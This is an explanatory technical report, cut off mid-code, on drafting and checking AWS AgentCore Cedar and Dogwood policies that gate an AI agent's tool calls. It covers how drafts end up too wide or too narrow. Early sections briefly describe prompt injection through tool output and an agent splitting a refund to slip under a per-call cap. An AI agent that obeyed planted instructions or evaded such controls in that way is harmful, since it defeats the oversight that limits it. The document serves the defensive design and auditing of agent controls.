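# Generating AI agent policies from written rules and from AWS IAM permissions: accuracy, excess access and how to check for it

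## What an agent policy is and what it means for one to be too wide or too narrow

An agent policy is a set of machine-checked rules that determines which actions an AI agent may take. An AI agent is a large language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop so that the model can act as well as answer. It acts through tool calls, which are requests for the program to run a named function with given arguments, such as a function that refunds a customer. The policy sits between the agent and its tools and allows or blocks each call.

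Writing these rules by hand takes someone who knows both the business and the policy language. Software can now draft them from an organisation's written rules, which a language model translates, or from its existing permissions in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), Amazon's cloud access control system. Either method can produce valid code that allows calls nobody approved or blocks calls the agent needs for its work.

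The rules sit outside the agent because nobody can predict what the model will request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted actor. The model can make up a harmful action, or it can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the text a tool returns (prompt injection). Prompt injection can also bypass limits written into the model's own instructions. Checks inside each tool's code are harder to bypass, but they end up scattered over many services, where auditors struggle to follow them. People who must approve every call soon tire of reading what they approve. A single checkpoint outside the agent avoids these problems, but it covers only the calls that pass through it, and its protection is only as good as its rules.

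### One refund, from the agent to the tool

AWS sells such a checkpoint as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its platform for running agents. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine attached to the gateway stores the rules and checks every call against them. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a call for a $450 refund through the system.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 12345 and the agent decides to issue it. The gateway receives a tool call and a signed token. The tool call is a message in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It contains the function name, `RefundTool___process_refund`, an order ID of 12345 and an amount of 450. The token's claims give the user's ID as user-123, username as refund-agent and role as admin.

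The gateway uses these to build an authorisation request with four parts. The principal is the caller, here user-123, with the token's claims attached as tags. The action is the operation, which the gateway takes from the tool's name. The resource is what the operation acts on, which in AgentCore is always the gateway itself, not the order or the customer's account. The context contains the call's arguments.

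The engine then compares the request with its rules. They are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS in which each rule permits or forbids a principal to take an action on a resource under stated conditions. This is the rule that decides the refund, with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
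  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The first word, `permit`, is the rule's effect; the alternative is `forbid`. The three lines in round brackets are its scope. `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` matches any user who signed in with the kind of token described above. The `action` line restricts the rule to the refund function. The `resource` line restricts it to one gateway, identified by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the unique identifier AWS gives each resource.

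The conditions follow `when`, and `&&` means that all of them must hold. The amount must be below 500, the token must include a username, and that username must be refund-agent. User-123 meets all three conditions with a refund of 450, so the engine returns ALLOW and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. A refund of 700 would fail the first condition and, if no other rule permitted it, the call would not reach the tool.

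The username is more trustworthy than the amount because it comes from the token, which, as AWS points out, the model cannot invent or alter. The model supplies the amount. The rule can keep the amount below 500, but it cannot check whether the customer is owed 450 dollars or whether order 12345 cost that much, because neither fact is in the request.

A rule can refer only to the tools, arguments, identities and attributes declared in the schema. AgentCore generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools, as described in AWS's *Schema constraints*. Each tool becomes one action, and each argument gets a Cedar type, such as `Long` for a whole number or `Decimal` for a number that may have a fraction. Validation rejects a rule that names a tool or argument missing from the schema, but it doesn't catch a rule that names the wrong existing tool or sets the limit at 5,000 instead of 500.

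### How Cedar rules combine

An engine usually holds many rules, and several may match the same call. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives three principles for combining them:

1. Cedar denies everything by default.
2. A matching `forbid` always wins, even if a `permit` matches too.
3. A call goes through only if at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` does.

The order of the rules makes no difference. Suppose the refund tool has a fault and an administrator adds a `forbid` with the same action and gateway but no conditions. AWS recommends this pattern for switching off one tool while the others keep working. The 450-dollar refund still satisfies the `permit` above, but the engine now denies it and will keep denying it even if someone adds more permits.

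AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that an `unless` clause on a `forbid` only limits the prohibition and never grants permission. An engine whose only rule forbids refunds `unless` the amount is below 500 would therefore deny every refund, including those below 500. Such a rule is easy to misread as allowing the smaller refunds.

When Cedar cannot evaluate a condition, for instance because it reads an attribute that does not exist, it skips the whole rule and decides using the others. Cedar's documentation justifies this with an example: if errors led to denial, adding a faulty 101st policy to an application that runs well on 100 could suddenly block every request. But a skipped `forbid` can allow the call it was meant to stop, whereas a skipped `permit` can only reduce access, which is a good reason to validate rules against the schema before using them.

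Cedar also evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones, so an agent can get around the rule above by splitting a 900-dollar refund into two of 450 dollars. Dogwood, a second open-source language from AWS, accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions on what the agent has already done in the session. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if a sale of the same stock and number of shares was approved within the previous hour. Other Dogwood conditions count earlier events or add up their amounts, so a rule could cap the total refunded. However, the total would restart from zero in each new session, and the caller supplies the session ID. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Cedar's tools for mathematical analysis do not work on these history conditions, which is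 why AWS built a separate language instead of changing Cedar.

AWS previewed AgentCore Policy at its re:Invent conference in December 2025 and made it generally available on 3 March 2026, with a feature that turns plain English into Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Dogwood followed around the end of July 2026. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now treats it as the language for writing AgentCore policies, though Cedar is still fully supported. AWS Greenlight followed as a preview in December 2026. It drafts policies from an organisation's documents and logs and, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), deploys the approved ones to the AgentCore gateway.

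### IAM and the second layer of control

IAM is much older than any of these products, and it controls something else: which operations on Amazon's cloud an identity may perform. An identity can be a user or a role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or a service takes on for a while, and services do most of their work under roles. The AgentCore gateway has one, its execution role. If the refund tool is a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, the execution role needs a statement along these lines:

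```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-west-2:123456789012:function:process-refund"
}
```

IAM's terms are close to Cedar's. The statement leaves out the principal because it is whoever holds the role. The action is a cloud operation, here running a Lambda function, and the resource is the one function the role may run. An asterisk is a wildcard, so a resource ending in `function:*` would let the role run every function in that account and region, including any added later.

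A statement can also carry a condition. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* uses one so that the AgentCore service can take on the execution role only when it acts for the customer's own account. A statement can also have the effect `Deny`. AWS suggests an explicit deny, with a wildcard covering every agent runtime in the account, for customers who never want a caller to pass along another user's ID. IAM denies by default, and an explicit deny overrides any allow. Cedar combines rules in much the same way by design, and AWS describes its approach as the one customers already know from IAM.

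The Cedar policy and the IAM role are separate layers, and the refund happens only if both allow it. Cedar has to permit the tool call, and the execution role has to allow the gateway to run the function. The function usually has its own role too, and if that role does not allow it to write to the payments table, the refund fails after the gateway has approved it. Failures in the IAM layer can look like policy errors. For example, an execution role needs three permissions to consult the policy engine, and AWS warns that without them the gateway denies every tool call, even when a matching `permit` is in place.

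Neither the IAM policy nor the gateway's Cedar policy can replace the other. IAM permissions for running the refund function are the same whether the refund is 5 dollars or 50,000, so no statement about `lambda:InvokeFunction` can express the 500-dollar limit. The Cedar policy can express that limit, but it can't control which tables the function reads or writes once it is running.

Roles are also often wider than any single agent needs, since several agents may share one. AWS only recently previewed a way to tell such agents apart, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. A gateway policy that is too wide may do no harm for months if the role behind it is narrow, until someone widens the role for a different agent.

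### The permit set and the intended set

To say exactly what is wrong with a policy, it helps to think of it as a set of requests. Take every request that the schema makes possible: every user, tool and combination of arguments. The permit set of a policy P, written S(P), is the set of those requests that P allows. Cedar's principles give it a simple form. If A₁ to Aₘ are the sets of requests that satisfy each `permit`, and B₁ to Bₙ the sets that satisfy each `forbid`, then

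S(P) = (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ) \ (B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ)

where ∪ joins sets together and \ takes the second set away from the first. It follows that a new `permit` can never shrink the permit set and a new `forbid` can never enlarge it. (For a Dogwood policy the members of the set are requests paired with session histories, since the same request may pass at ten o'clock and fail at eleven.)

Edits inside a rule are harder to judge by eye. AWS gives the example of a retailer whose policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This makes the rule looser, even though it is longer and looks stricter, because limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now get the discount.

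One rule can also cancel another, even when each looks correct on its own. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold-tier customers, and a second forbids refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. The `permit` adds no requests to the permit set, because every request that satisfies it also satisfies the `forbid`.

Against S(P) stands the intended set I, the requests that the policy's owner means to allow. The policy is semantically correct when S(P) = I, which is a much stronger property than valid syntax. It can fail in two ways:

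- Excess access is S(P) \ I, the requests that the policy allows and the owner did not intend. If there is even one, the policy is too wide.
- Missing access is I \ S(P), the requests that the owner intended and the policy denies. If there is even one, the policy is too narrow.

These are not opposite ends of a scale, and one policy can be both. AWS's own documentation supplies a case. In AWS's introduction to Cedar the requirement is that only a user named John can process refunds, up to a limit of "$500 or less". The rule printed beneath it has the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. Here is how it treats four refunds that John might request, if the tool takes whole dollars:

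| Amount | Policy's decision | Owner's intention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | allow | allow | correct |
| 500 | deny | allow | missing access |
| 501 | deny | deny | correct |
| −50 | allow | deny | excess access |

The error at 500 comes from confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The error at −50 arises because the requirement doesn't address negative amounts. Cedar's integers can be negative, so −50 counts as less than 500, and nothing in the rule excludes it. Depending on the tool, a refund of −$50 might fail or might charge the customer. Yet "$500 or less", taken literally, also covers −50. The set I therefore has to consist of the requests the owner means to allow, which may differ from those the owner's sentence covers. This also means that a faithful translation of a written rule can still be too wide.

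A few test calls reveal little about S(P). The token in the refund example carries the role admin as well as the username refund-agent. A draft rule that let any admin refund less than 500 dollars would produce the same result for that call as the correct rule, but it would also let every administrator in the company use the refund tool. Testing every call is impossible because a single whole-number argument has about 18 billion billion possible values.

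Missing access is also usually easier to notice than excess access, because work stops and someone complains. Excess access goes unnoticed until an agent makes a call it should not have been able to make. Missing access can go unnoticed in one case, when a policy wrongly blocks a whole tool. According to AWS, when an agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny. The agent may then never try to use the blocked tool, and the log may contain no refused call.

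### Ceilings and floors

Nobody has a complete list of I. If the owner could write one, it would already be the policy. Owners can usually list only some things that must never happen and some that must always work.

A ceiling C is the largest set of requests a policy may allow. The policy respects it when S(P) ⊆ C, meaning that every request it allows is in C. A floor F is the set of requests the policy must allow, and the policy respects it when F ⊆ S(P). For the refund tool, the ceiling might exclude all refunds of 1,000 dollars or more, and the floor might contain every refund of 1 to 100 dollars by refund-agent.

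If the owner has chosen the limits well, the ceiling includes everything intended and the floor includes only things that are intended, so F ⊆ I ⊆ C. A policy that allows anything outside the ceiling is then too wide, and one that denies anything in the floor is too narrow. But a policy can respect both limits and still be too wide or too narrow. In the example, the owner wanted refund-agent to have a limit of 500 dollars, yet a draft that allows any refund below 900 dollars respects both the ceiling and the floor, and so does one that stops at 101. Catching those drafts would require a ceiling and floor that are closer together, and the closer they are, the more of the intended set the owner has to spell out.

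## Translating written rules into a policy, step by step

Many organisations already have compliance manuals and operating procedures for human staff that contain some of the rules they want an agent to follow. AgentCore's policy authoring feature turns such a document into policies in Dogwood, a history-aware extension of Cedar. A language model translates the document and a compiler checks the result. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a retail bank whose agent verifies callers, files disputes, refunds disputed charges and moves money between a customer's own accounts.

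### The inputs

The bank supplies its rule document. AWS recommends cutting it down to just the rules, because the feature translates rules and does not summarise documents that mix them with background and commentary. AWS Greenlight accepts a much wider range of input. According to Help Net Security, its language model can draft policies from business data, runbooks and logs of past tool calls, and a developer starts the process by typing "govern my agent" into a coding assistant.

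The other main input is the schema, which AgentCore builds from the agent's MCP tool manifest. These are the bank's tools:

| Tool | What it does | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | checks who the caller is | `account` | `verified` |
| `initiate_transfer` | moves money between the customer's accounts | `account`, `dest_account`, `amount` | `confirmation` |
| `issue_refund` | reverses a disputed charge | `account`, `charge_id`, `amount` | `refunded` |
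| `file_dispute` | opens a dispute | `account`, `description` | `case_id` |
| `request_approval` | asks a supervisor to approve a charge | `charge_id` | `approved` |

The model also receives the identity claims that a policy may mention, along with a list of checks from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS service that screens free text. The bank needs one of these checks to block dispute descriptions that contain a Social Security number. The check returns a confidence score, and the policy blocks the filing if the score reaches a threshold. The bank's rule gives no threshold, so the translation uses the default of 0.2, which the bank's compliance team did not choose.

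### From document to checked policy

The pipeline first splits the document into single rules, each about a particular tool or group of tools. Rules written for people often combine several obligations, sometimes in one numbered clause.

Splitting a sentence into separate rules is riskier for permissions than for prohibitions. The bank allows refunds only in business hours and only up to 2,500 dollars. If the pipeline turned that sentence into two permits, one for the hours and one for the amount, the agent could refund 10,000 dollars at noon or 2,000 dollars at midnight, because a refund would need to satisfy only one of them. Both conditions have to stay in one permit, as they do in AWS's translation. A sentence that forbids refunds at night and refunds above 2,500 dollars could safely become two forbids.

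Next, the pipeline checks whether Dogwood can express each rule and sets aside any that Dogwood can't. This comes before translation because a model asked to translate such a rule might produce a policy that compiles but enforces the wrong thing.

The model then translates the remaining rules, using the names in the schema. Finally, Dogwood's command-line tools, which AWS publishes with the language, check that each candidate policy parses and uses only names from the schema. If a candidate fails, the pipeline returns the error messages to the model for another attempt, up to a fixed number of rounds.

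The error messages help the model write valid code, but that code may still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose a rule limits refunds per customer and the model writes `context.input.customer`, a field that the refund tool doesn't have. Replacing it with `context.input.account` would fix the error, but a customer with three accounts could then get three times the limit.

The pipeline returns a list of the policies that passed, each with the rule it came from, and a list of the rules it set aside. AWS does not explain which list, if either, includes a rule that still fails after the last round, so an owner should check that every rule in the original document appears in one of them. The owner also has to judge whether each policy means what the document means, because the compiler cannot check this.

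### Refunds in business hours, up to 2,500 dollars

The bank defines business hours as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC. Here is AWS's translation of the refund rule, with explanatory comments after the double slashes:

```
permit (
  principal,  // any caller
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",  // refunds only
  resource  // any gateway
)
when {
  context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&  // from 9:00
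  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")  // until 17:00
}
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };  // up to 2,500
```

The scope puts no constraints on `principal` or `resource`, so the rule applies to every caller and every gateway that uses the policy engine. The bank's sentence doesn't specify a caller, and neither does the translation. On a deployed gateway, the refund tool's name would have a prefix, as in `RefundTool___process_refund`.

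The first `when` clause uses the time at which the engine decides whether to allow the call. `toTime()` converts the date and time into the time since midnight, which the clause compares with 9 hours and 17 hours. The second `when` clause compares the amount in the call with 2,500. Both clauses must be true for the rule to permit the call. The engine would allow a refund of 2,500 dollars at 16:30, but this rule would not permit 2,501 dollars at 16:30 or 100 dollars at 17:30.

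The number 2500 has no unit. If the refund tool counts in cents, the policy limits refunds to 25 dollars. The schema describes `amount` only as a whole number, so the compiler accepts the rule whether the tool counts in dollars or cents.

Under AWS's convention, a rule that grants a capability becomes a `permit` and a rule that limits one becomes a `forbid`. The bank's sentence does both, since it allows some refunds and excludes all others. Written as a `permit`, it excludes the others only while no other rule permits them. If the bank later adds a `permit` that lets supervisors refund any amount, a supervisor's agent can make a 10,000-dollar refund at midnight. A `forbid` would block that refund, but the bank would also need a `permit` before any refund could go through.

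### Transfers only after an identity check

Another of the bank's rules prohibits a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes. Nothing in the transfer request shows whether that happened, so the policy has to look at the session's history:

```
permit (
  principal,  // any caller
  action == AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer",  // transfers only
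  resource  // any gateway
)
when temporal {  // look at past events
  formerly within 15m  // how far back
  AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity"::response{  // which event
    eventResource: resource,  // same gateway
    input.account: context.input.account,  // same account
    output.verified: true  // caller passed
  }
};
```

The word `temporal` marks a condition on past events. `formerly within 15m` means that the event described next, a `response` from `verify_identity`, must have occurred in the last 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, Dogwood records three kinds of event: a `request` when the engine authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

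The lines in the inner brackets narrow down which response counts:

- `eventResource: resource` requires the earlier call to have gone through the same gateway. AWS's guide makes this line compulsory in every condition on a past event, though the bank example in its post leaves it out, presumably for brevity.
- `input.account: context.input.account` requires the two calls to concern the same account. The first name refers to the account in the earlier call and the second to the account in the transfer now awaiting a decision.
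- `output.verified: true` requires the identity check to have succeeded. A caller who fails the check also produces a `response`, because the tool itself worked, but the response contains `verified: false`.

Suppose the agent verifies the caller for account A at 10:00 and the engine has no other rules about transfers:

| Time | Requested transfer | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | from account A | allow | successful check 10 minutes earlier |
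| 10:10 | from account B | deny | the check was for account A |
| 10:20 | from account A | deny | the check is 20 minutes old |

Timing can also cause a wrong denial. Dogwood records a response shortly after the call completes, and AWS advises waiting for that record before making a call that depends on it. Agents often issue several calls in parallel, and InfoQ (2026) warns that a policy that looks correct when calls run one at a time can fail when they run in parallel. If an agent sent the identity check and the transfer together, the transfer would be denied even if the caller passed the check.

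The transfer rule also needs a separate `permit` for `verify_identity`, because the engine denies by default. Without it, the engine blocks every identity check, the session never records a successful response, and the engine blocks every transfer too. The bank's document may never mention this permission, since a manual for human staff has little reason to state that they may check a caller's identity.

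AWS's post includes six translated policies for the bank, and together they have this gap. One permits refunds and another permits transfers. The other four are forbids: one caps the total transferred in 12 hours, one limits refund attempts, one blocks Social Security numbers in disputes, and one blocks refunds above 500 dollars unless a supervisor has approved the charge in the last 30 minutes. None permits `verify_identity`, `request_approval` or `file_dispute`. If the bank loaded only these six policies, its agent could only make small refunds in business hours.

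AWS's post and guide also disagree about whether Dogwood counts blocked calls. The bank allows no more than three refund attempts on an account within an hour, and the translation enforces this by counting `request` events. According to the post, a blocked attempt still counts towards the limit, but according to the guide, Dogwood records a `request` only for an authorised call. Suppose the agent refunds an account at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20, and the engine blocks a fourth attempt at 10:30. If blocked attempts count, an attempt at 11:05 is the fourth within an hour and fails. If they don't, it is the third and succeeds. A bank that relies on this limit should test it on its own gateway.

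### Rules that cannot become a policy

AWS describes four kinds of rule that the pipeline should set aside. Its examples all sound like reasonable things for a bank to require:

| Rule in the document | Why the engine cannot enforce it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | It names no action, argument or caller to check | Put it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations |
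| Redact Social Security numbers from dispute descriptions before storing them | It asks for a change to the call, and the engine can only allow or deny | Redact the text elsewhere, or block such filings |
| No wire transfers at weekends or on US federal holidays | Dogwood has no test for the day of the week and no holiday calendar | Look for a nearby rule that Dogwood supports, or enforce this one in the transfer system |
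| At most ten transfers a day per customer, across all of that customer's sessions | The engine looks at one session at a time | Count transfers in a system that sees every session |

A better version of the language could fix only the holiday rule. Dogwood can already compare the current time with fixed points in time, so a bank might be able to list next year's holidays individually, but someone would have to update the list every year. Rewording the ten-transfer rule won't help, because it depends on information from outside the session. AWS generally advises rewriting a rejected rule, moving it to another control, or accepting that people will have to apply it.

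The pipeline can also sort a rule wrongly. If it rejects a prohibition that Dogwood could have enforced, the policy is too permissive, and if it rejects such a permission, the policy is too restrictive. The owner can find both errors in the list of rejected rules. It is harder to find a rule that the pipeline should have rejected but accepted. For example, if the pipeline accepts the holiday rule and the model turns it into a ban on transfers outside office hours, the result compiles and appears among the finished policies.

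### Requesting a draft through the API

Software can request a translation by calling AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* operation. Its documentation describes the output as Cedar, the language AgentCore's authoring feature originally produced. The customer must first have a deployed gateway and a policy engine.

The request specifies the policy engine, the resource that the policy concerns, a name for the job and a plain-language description of the policy. The caller can add a token so that a retry doesn't start the same job again.

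The service immediately returns HTTP status 202, which means it has accepted the job. The response contains the job's identifiers, timestamps, a status and a text field for initial findings. The status is `GENERATING` while the job runs and then `GENERATED` or `GENERATE_FAILED`, with a list of reasons. A fourth status, `DELETE_FAILED`, means that a deletion failed.

A successful job produces drafts, which have no effect on the gateway. The owner has to create a policy from a draft in a separate step. AWS deletes drafts after seven days, but policies created from them do not expire. An organisation whose compliance committee meets once a month would lose its drafts before the committee saw them. Running the job again may not produce the same code, because a language model writes the drafts. The organisation would do better to save the text of each draft along with the sentence it came from.

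AWS advises customers to review the drafts and test them in log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS may process the description in another region, which matters to customers with strict rules about where data may go, but it keeps European requests within the European Union and American ones within the United States.

### Having the model fill in a template

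In AgentCore, the model writes the policy and the compiler can only accept or reject it. The main alternative is to have the model fill in a form, which an ordinary program then turns into a policy. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested one such system, NGAC-IR, in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*.

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that represents a policy as a graph. The nodes are users, resources and their attributes, such as "doctor" or "patient record". The policy has four kinds of relation:

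- An assignment places one node inside another, such as doctors inside medical staff.
- An association permits a group of users to perform certain operations on a group of resources.
- A prohibition denies such operations and overrides any association that grants them.
- An obligation makes the system respond to an event, for example by sending data to a billing system once a student has registered.

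The "IR" in the system's name stands for intermediate representation, the form in which the model records each rule. For the sentence "doctors may read patient records", the model records an association with doctor as the subject, read as the action and patient record as the target. It also records the strength of the rule, here "may", and any condition. The system gives the model the two preceding sentences and six completed examples.

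A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a grammar blocks every token that would break the form. Users and resources have separate types in the form, so the model cannot write a rule with a patient record as the user and a doctor as the resource. The grammar also prevents the model from labeling a prohibition "may".

The compiler then creates nodes for doctor and patient record if they do not exist yet, and draws an edge labelled "read" between them. The compiler contains no language model, so the same form always gives the same graph. Each edge stores the number of the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious permission to that sentence.

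### How well the template worked

Habib and colleagues tested NGAC-IR on 714 sentences from public requirements documents. Of these, 585 describe iTrust, a health-record system, in two versions that earlier researchers prepared. Another 75 concern course registration, and 54 concern a conference-management system. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. It ran on one server with two consumer graphics cards. Translating all the sentences took about 20 minutes, and no text had to leave the server.

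The main measure was faithfulness, meaning that the extracted rules say what the sentence says apart from minor problems, such as a slightly too general name. The researchers marked the outputs without seeing which system had produced them. They compared NGAC-IR with their own earlier system, Text2NGAC, which uses several commercial models, and with Code4Policy, an earlier method from other researchers. They also had Qwen write NGAC rules directly, without the form:

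| System | Faithful | No problem at all | Sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGAC-IR | 95.7% | 77.0% | 31 |
| Text2NGAC | 90.2% | 73.0% | 70 |
| Qwen writing rules directly | 89.5% | 69.6% | 75 |
| Code4Policy | 83.9% | 51.7% | 115 |

The comparison with direct writing is the most useful for judging the design because both methods use the same model. The form cut the number of sentences with errors by more than half. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, it raised the share of faithful sentences from 80.1% to 91.7%.

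All 714 outputs compiled with the grammar, but 32 failed to compile when the researchers kept the form and removed the grammar. The grammar barely changed how often the output exactly matched an annotator's rules, which was 44.5% with it and 44.1% without. This rate is low because a sentence often has several correct translations, and two annotators may name the same resource differently.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers did the marking themselves, in a single pass with help from a language model, and a stricter marking guide would have produced a lower score. The marking was blind, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the 95.7% score. Four in five sentences describe one health-record system, and none comes from a document written to govern an AI agent.

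### Translating the rules back into English

NGAC-IR also checks whether the rules mean the same as the original sentences. A fixed template turns each rule back into an English sentence. A separate call to a language model then compares that sentence with the original, given the two sentences that precede the original, and judges whether the original states the rule. Five simpler checks, which use no model, look for gaps that this comparison cannot detect. One flags any sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" if the form records no permission or duty for it. People review whatever the checks flag.

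To test the judge, the researchers put errors into correct policies. In 120 cases they broadened a resource, for example by replacing a patient's medical identifier with the whole patient record. Text2NGAC's structural checks, which test only whether the graph is well formed, caught 9.2% of these errors, while the judge caught 90.8%. Across 650 inserted errors of six kinds, the judge caught 94.6%, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. It was less reliable on obligations, flagging 15 of 58 supposedly correct ones, though the researchers think many of those 15 were real mistakes in the reference policies.

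On NGAC-IR's own output, the full check sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a reviewer, including 26 of the 31 with errors. In most of the 31, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another, and the check found nearly all of those. But it missed three of the four sentences in which the model dropped a condition. Such errors are dangerous because a permission without its condition grants too much access, yet the remaining rule still reads like the original sentence.

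Conditions can also be lost after the model has produced the policy, because NIST's Policy Machine, the software that enforced the finished policies, cannot evaluate them. The standard export grants conditional permissions without their conditions, so students who may register until a deadline can register at any time. This made 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) broader than the sentences they came from. Habib and colleagues recommend a strict export, which leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for the application to handle. This prevents the excess access, but users lack the permitted access too until someone writes code to check the conditions.

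In a further test, the Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 access requests. The researchers derived the expected answers from the compiled graph, so the result shows that the software enforces the graph correctly, but not that the graph matches the sentences.

### What each design lets the model get wrong

The two designs prevent different errors:

| Possible error | Model writes Dogwood (AgentCore) | Model fills in a form (NGAC-IR) |
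|---|---|---|
| Code that does not compile | The compiler rejects it and the model tries again | The grammar prevents it |
| A name that does not exist | The compiler rejects it | The compiler creates a new node |
| An existing but wrong name | Possible | Possible |
| Permission and prohibition swapped | Possible | Possible |
| A lost condition | Possible | Possible |
| A wrong amount or time window | Possible | The form has no place for either |

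AgentCore checks names more strictly than NGAC-IR because it starts from a list of real tools, so the compiler detects when the model invents one. NGAC-IR takes its names from the sentences in the written rules, so a misnamed resource becomes a new node, and a prohibition on that node would not protect the real resource.

NGAC-IR is stricter about structure, partly because its format can express less. It cannot record quantities, so it cannot represent the bank's 2,500-dollar limit or the 15-minute limit on identity checks. At best, the model could record a named condition such as "amount within limit", which the Policy Machine would ignore. AgentCore can express both rules, but its model has to choose the comparison, the time window, the kind of event and the fields that link two calls, and the compiler will accept many wrong choices.

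A form for agent policies would need fields for all of these. Each field would be another value the model could get wrong, but the compiler could handle the parts that follow fixed rules. It could put all the conditions of a permission into one `permit`, add the required `eventResource` line, and warn the owner when a rule depends on a tool that no other rule permits.

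## How a translated policy comes out too wide or too narrow

Most translation errors that a compiler doesn't catch start with a written rule that is ambiguous or incomplete. The model has to pick an interpretation or fill the gap, and the code is valid even when the choice is wrong.

### An exception that lifts one limit too many

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested how well language models write Cedar. One of their examples comes from an accounts department: finance managers may pay only in business hours, and only approved invoices unless the request comes from the corporate network. It seems natural to write one permit for the normal case and another for the exception:

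```
// the normal case
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.isBusinessHours &&
  resource.invoice.status == "approved" &&
  principal.isFinanceManager
};

// the network exception
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.onCorporateNetwork &&  // nothing about the hours
  principal.isFinanceManager
};
```

The network permit leaves out business hours, so a manager on that network can pay at any time. The correct policy has a single permit, in which `||` means "or":

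```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.isBusinessHours &&
  (resource.invoice.status == "approved" || context.onCorporateNetwork) &&
  principal.isFinanceManager
};
```

(These rules are ordinary Cedar, with the payment as the resource. In AgentCore the resource would be the gateway.)

Write H for business hours, A for an approved invoice and N for the corporate network. The intended rule is H and (A or N), but the two permits together amount to (H and A) or N. For a finance manager there are eight combinations:

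| Business hours (H) | Approved (A) | Corporate network (N) | Intended: H and (A or N) | Written: (H and A) or N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow | correct |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow | correct |
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow | correct |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny | correct |
| no | yes | yes | deny | allow | excess access |
| no | yes | no | deny | deny | correct |
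| no | no | yes | deny | allow | excess access |
| no | no | no | deny | deny | correct |

The owner wants to allow three of the eight combinations, but the written policy allows five. One of the two extra combinations is a payment made at midnight from an office desk on an unapproved invoice. The two policies give the same result for every combination in business hours, so testing the draft only during the working day would not reveal the error.

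The model's mistake is understandable. If "unless" applies to the whole sentence, the network exception lifts both limits, and the two permits are correct. Zhou and colleagues also give a longer version of the rule that removes the ambiguity by stating each case separately. Outside business hours, nobody may pay. During business hours and off the network, a finance manager may pay only approved invoices. During business hours and on the network, a finance manager may pay any invoice, approved or not. Each row of the table falls under exactly one of these cases.

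A model can also drop the exception and write H and A. That policy is too narrow, because it blocks a manager on the corporate network from paying an unapproved invoice at noon.

Zhou and colleagues offer another repair, which keeps both permits and adds a prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
unless { context.isBusinessHours };
```

This gives ((H and A) or N) and H, which simplifies to H and (A or N). The two repairs therefore allow the same payments today. As with the retail bank's refund limits, only the `forbid` would also restrict permits that someone adds later. The `forbid` is therefore closer to the longer version of the rule, which bans every payment outside business hours.

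Writing safeguards as separate permits can disable several of them at once. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. The bank requires a fresh price before each trade, a limit of 60,000 dollars on all trades in a session, and an adviser's approval for any trade above 25,000 dollars. The paper lists these and two other safeguards as five separate permits for the trading tool, so a trade has to satisfy only one of them. If the agent looks up a price and four seconds later tries to buy shares for 30,000 dollars without approval, the fresh-price permit allows the trade, although AWS's table of expected results shows DENY for an unapproved trade of that size.

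The bank couldn't simply merge the five permits into one, because AWS limits each policy to three temporal operators. It would need one permit for trades and a `forbid` for each safeguard, such as this one for fresh prices:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"execute_trade", resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30s
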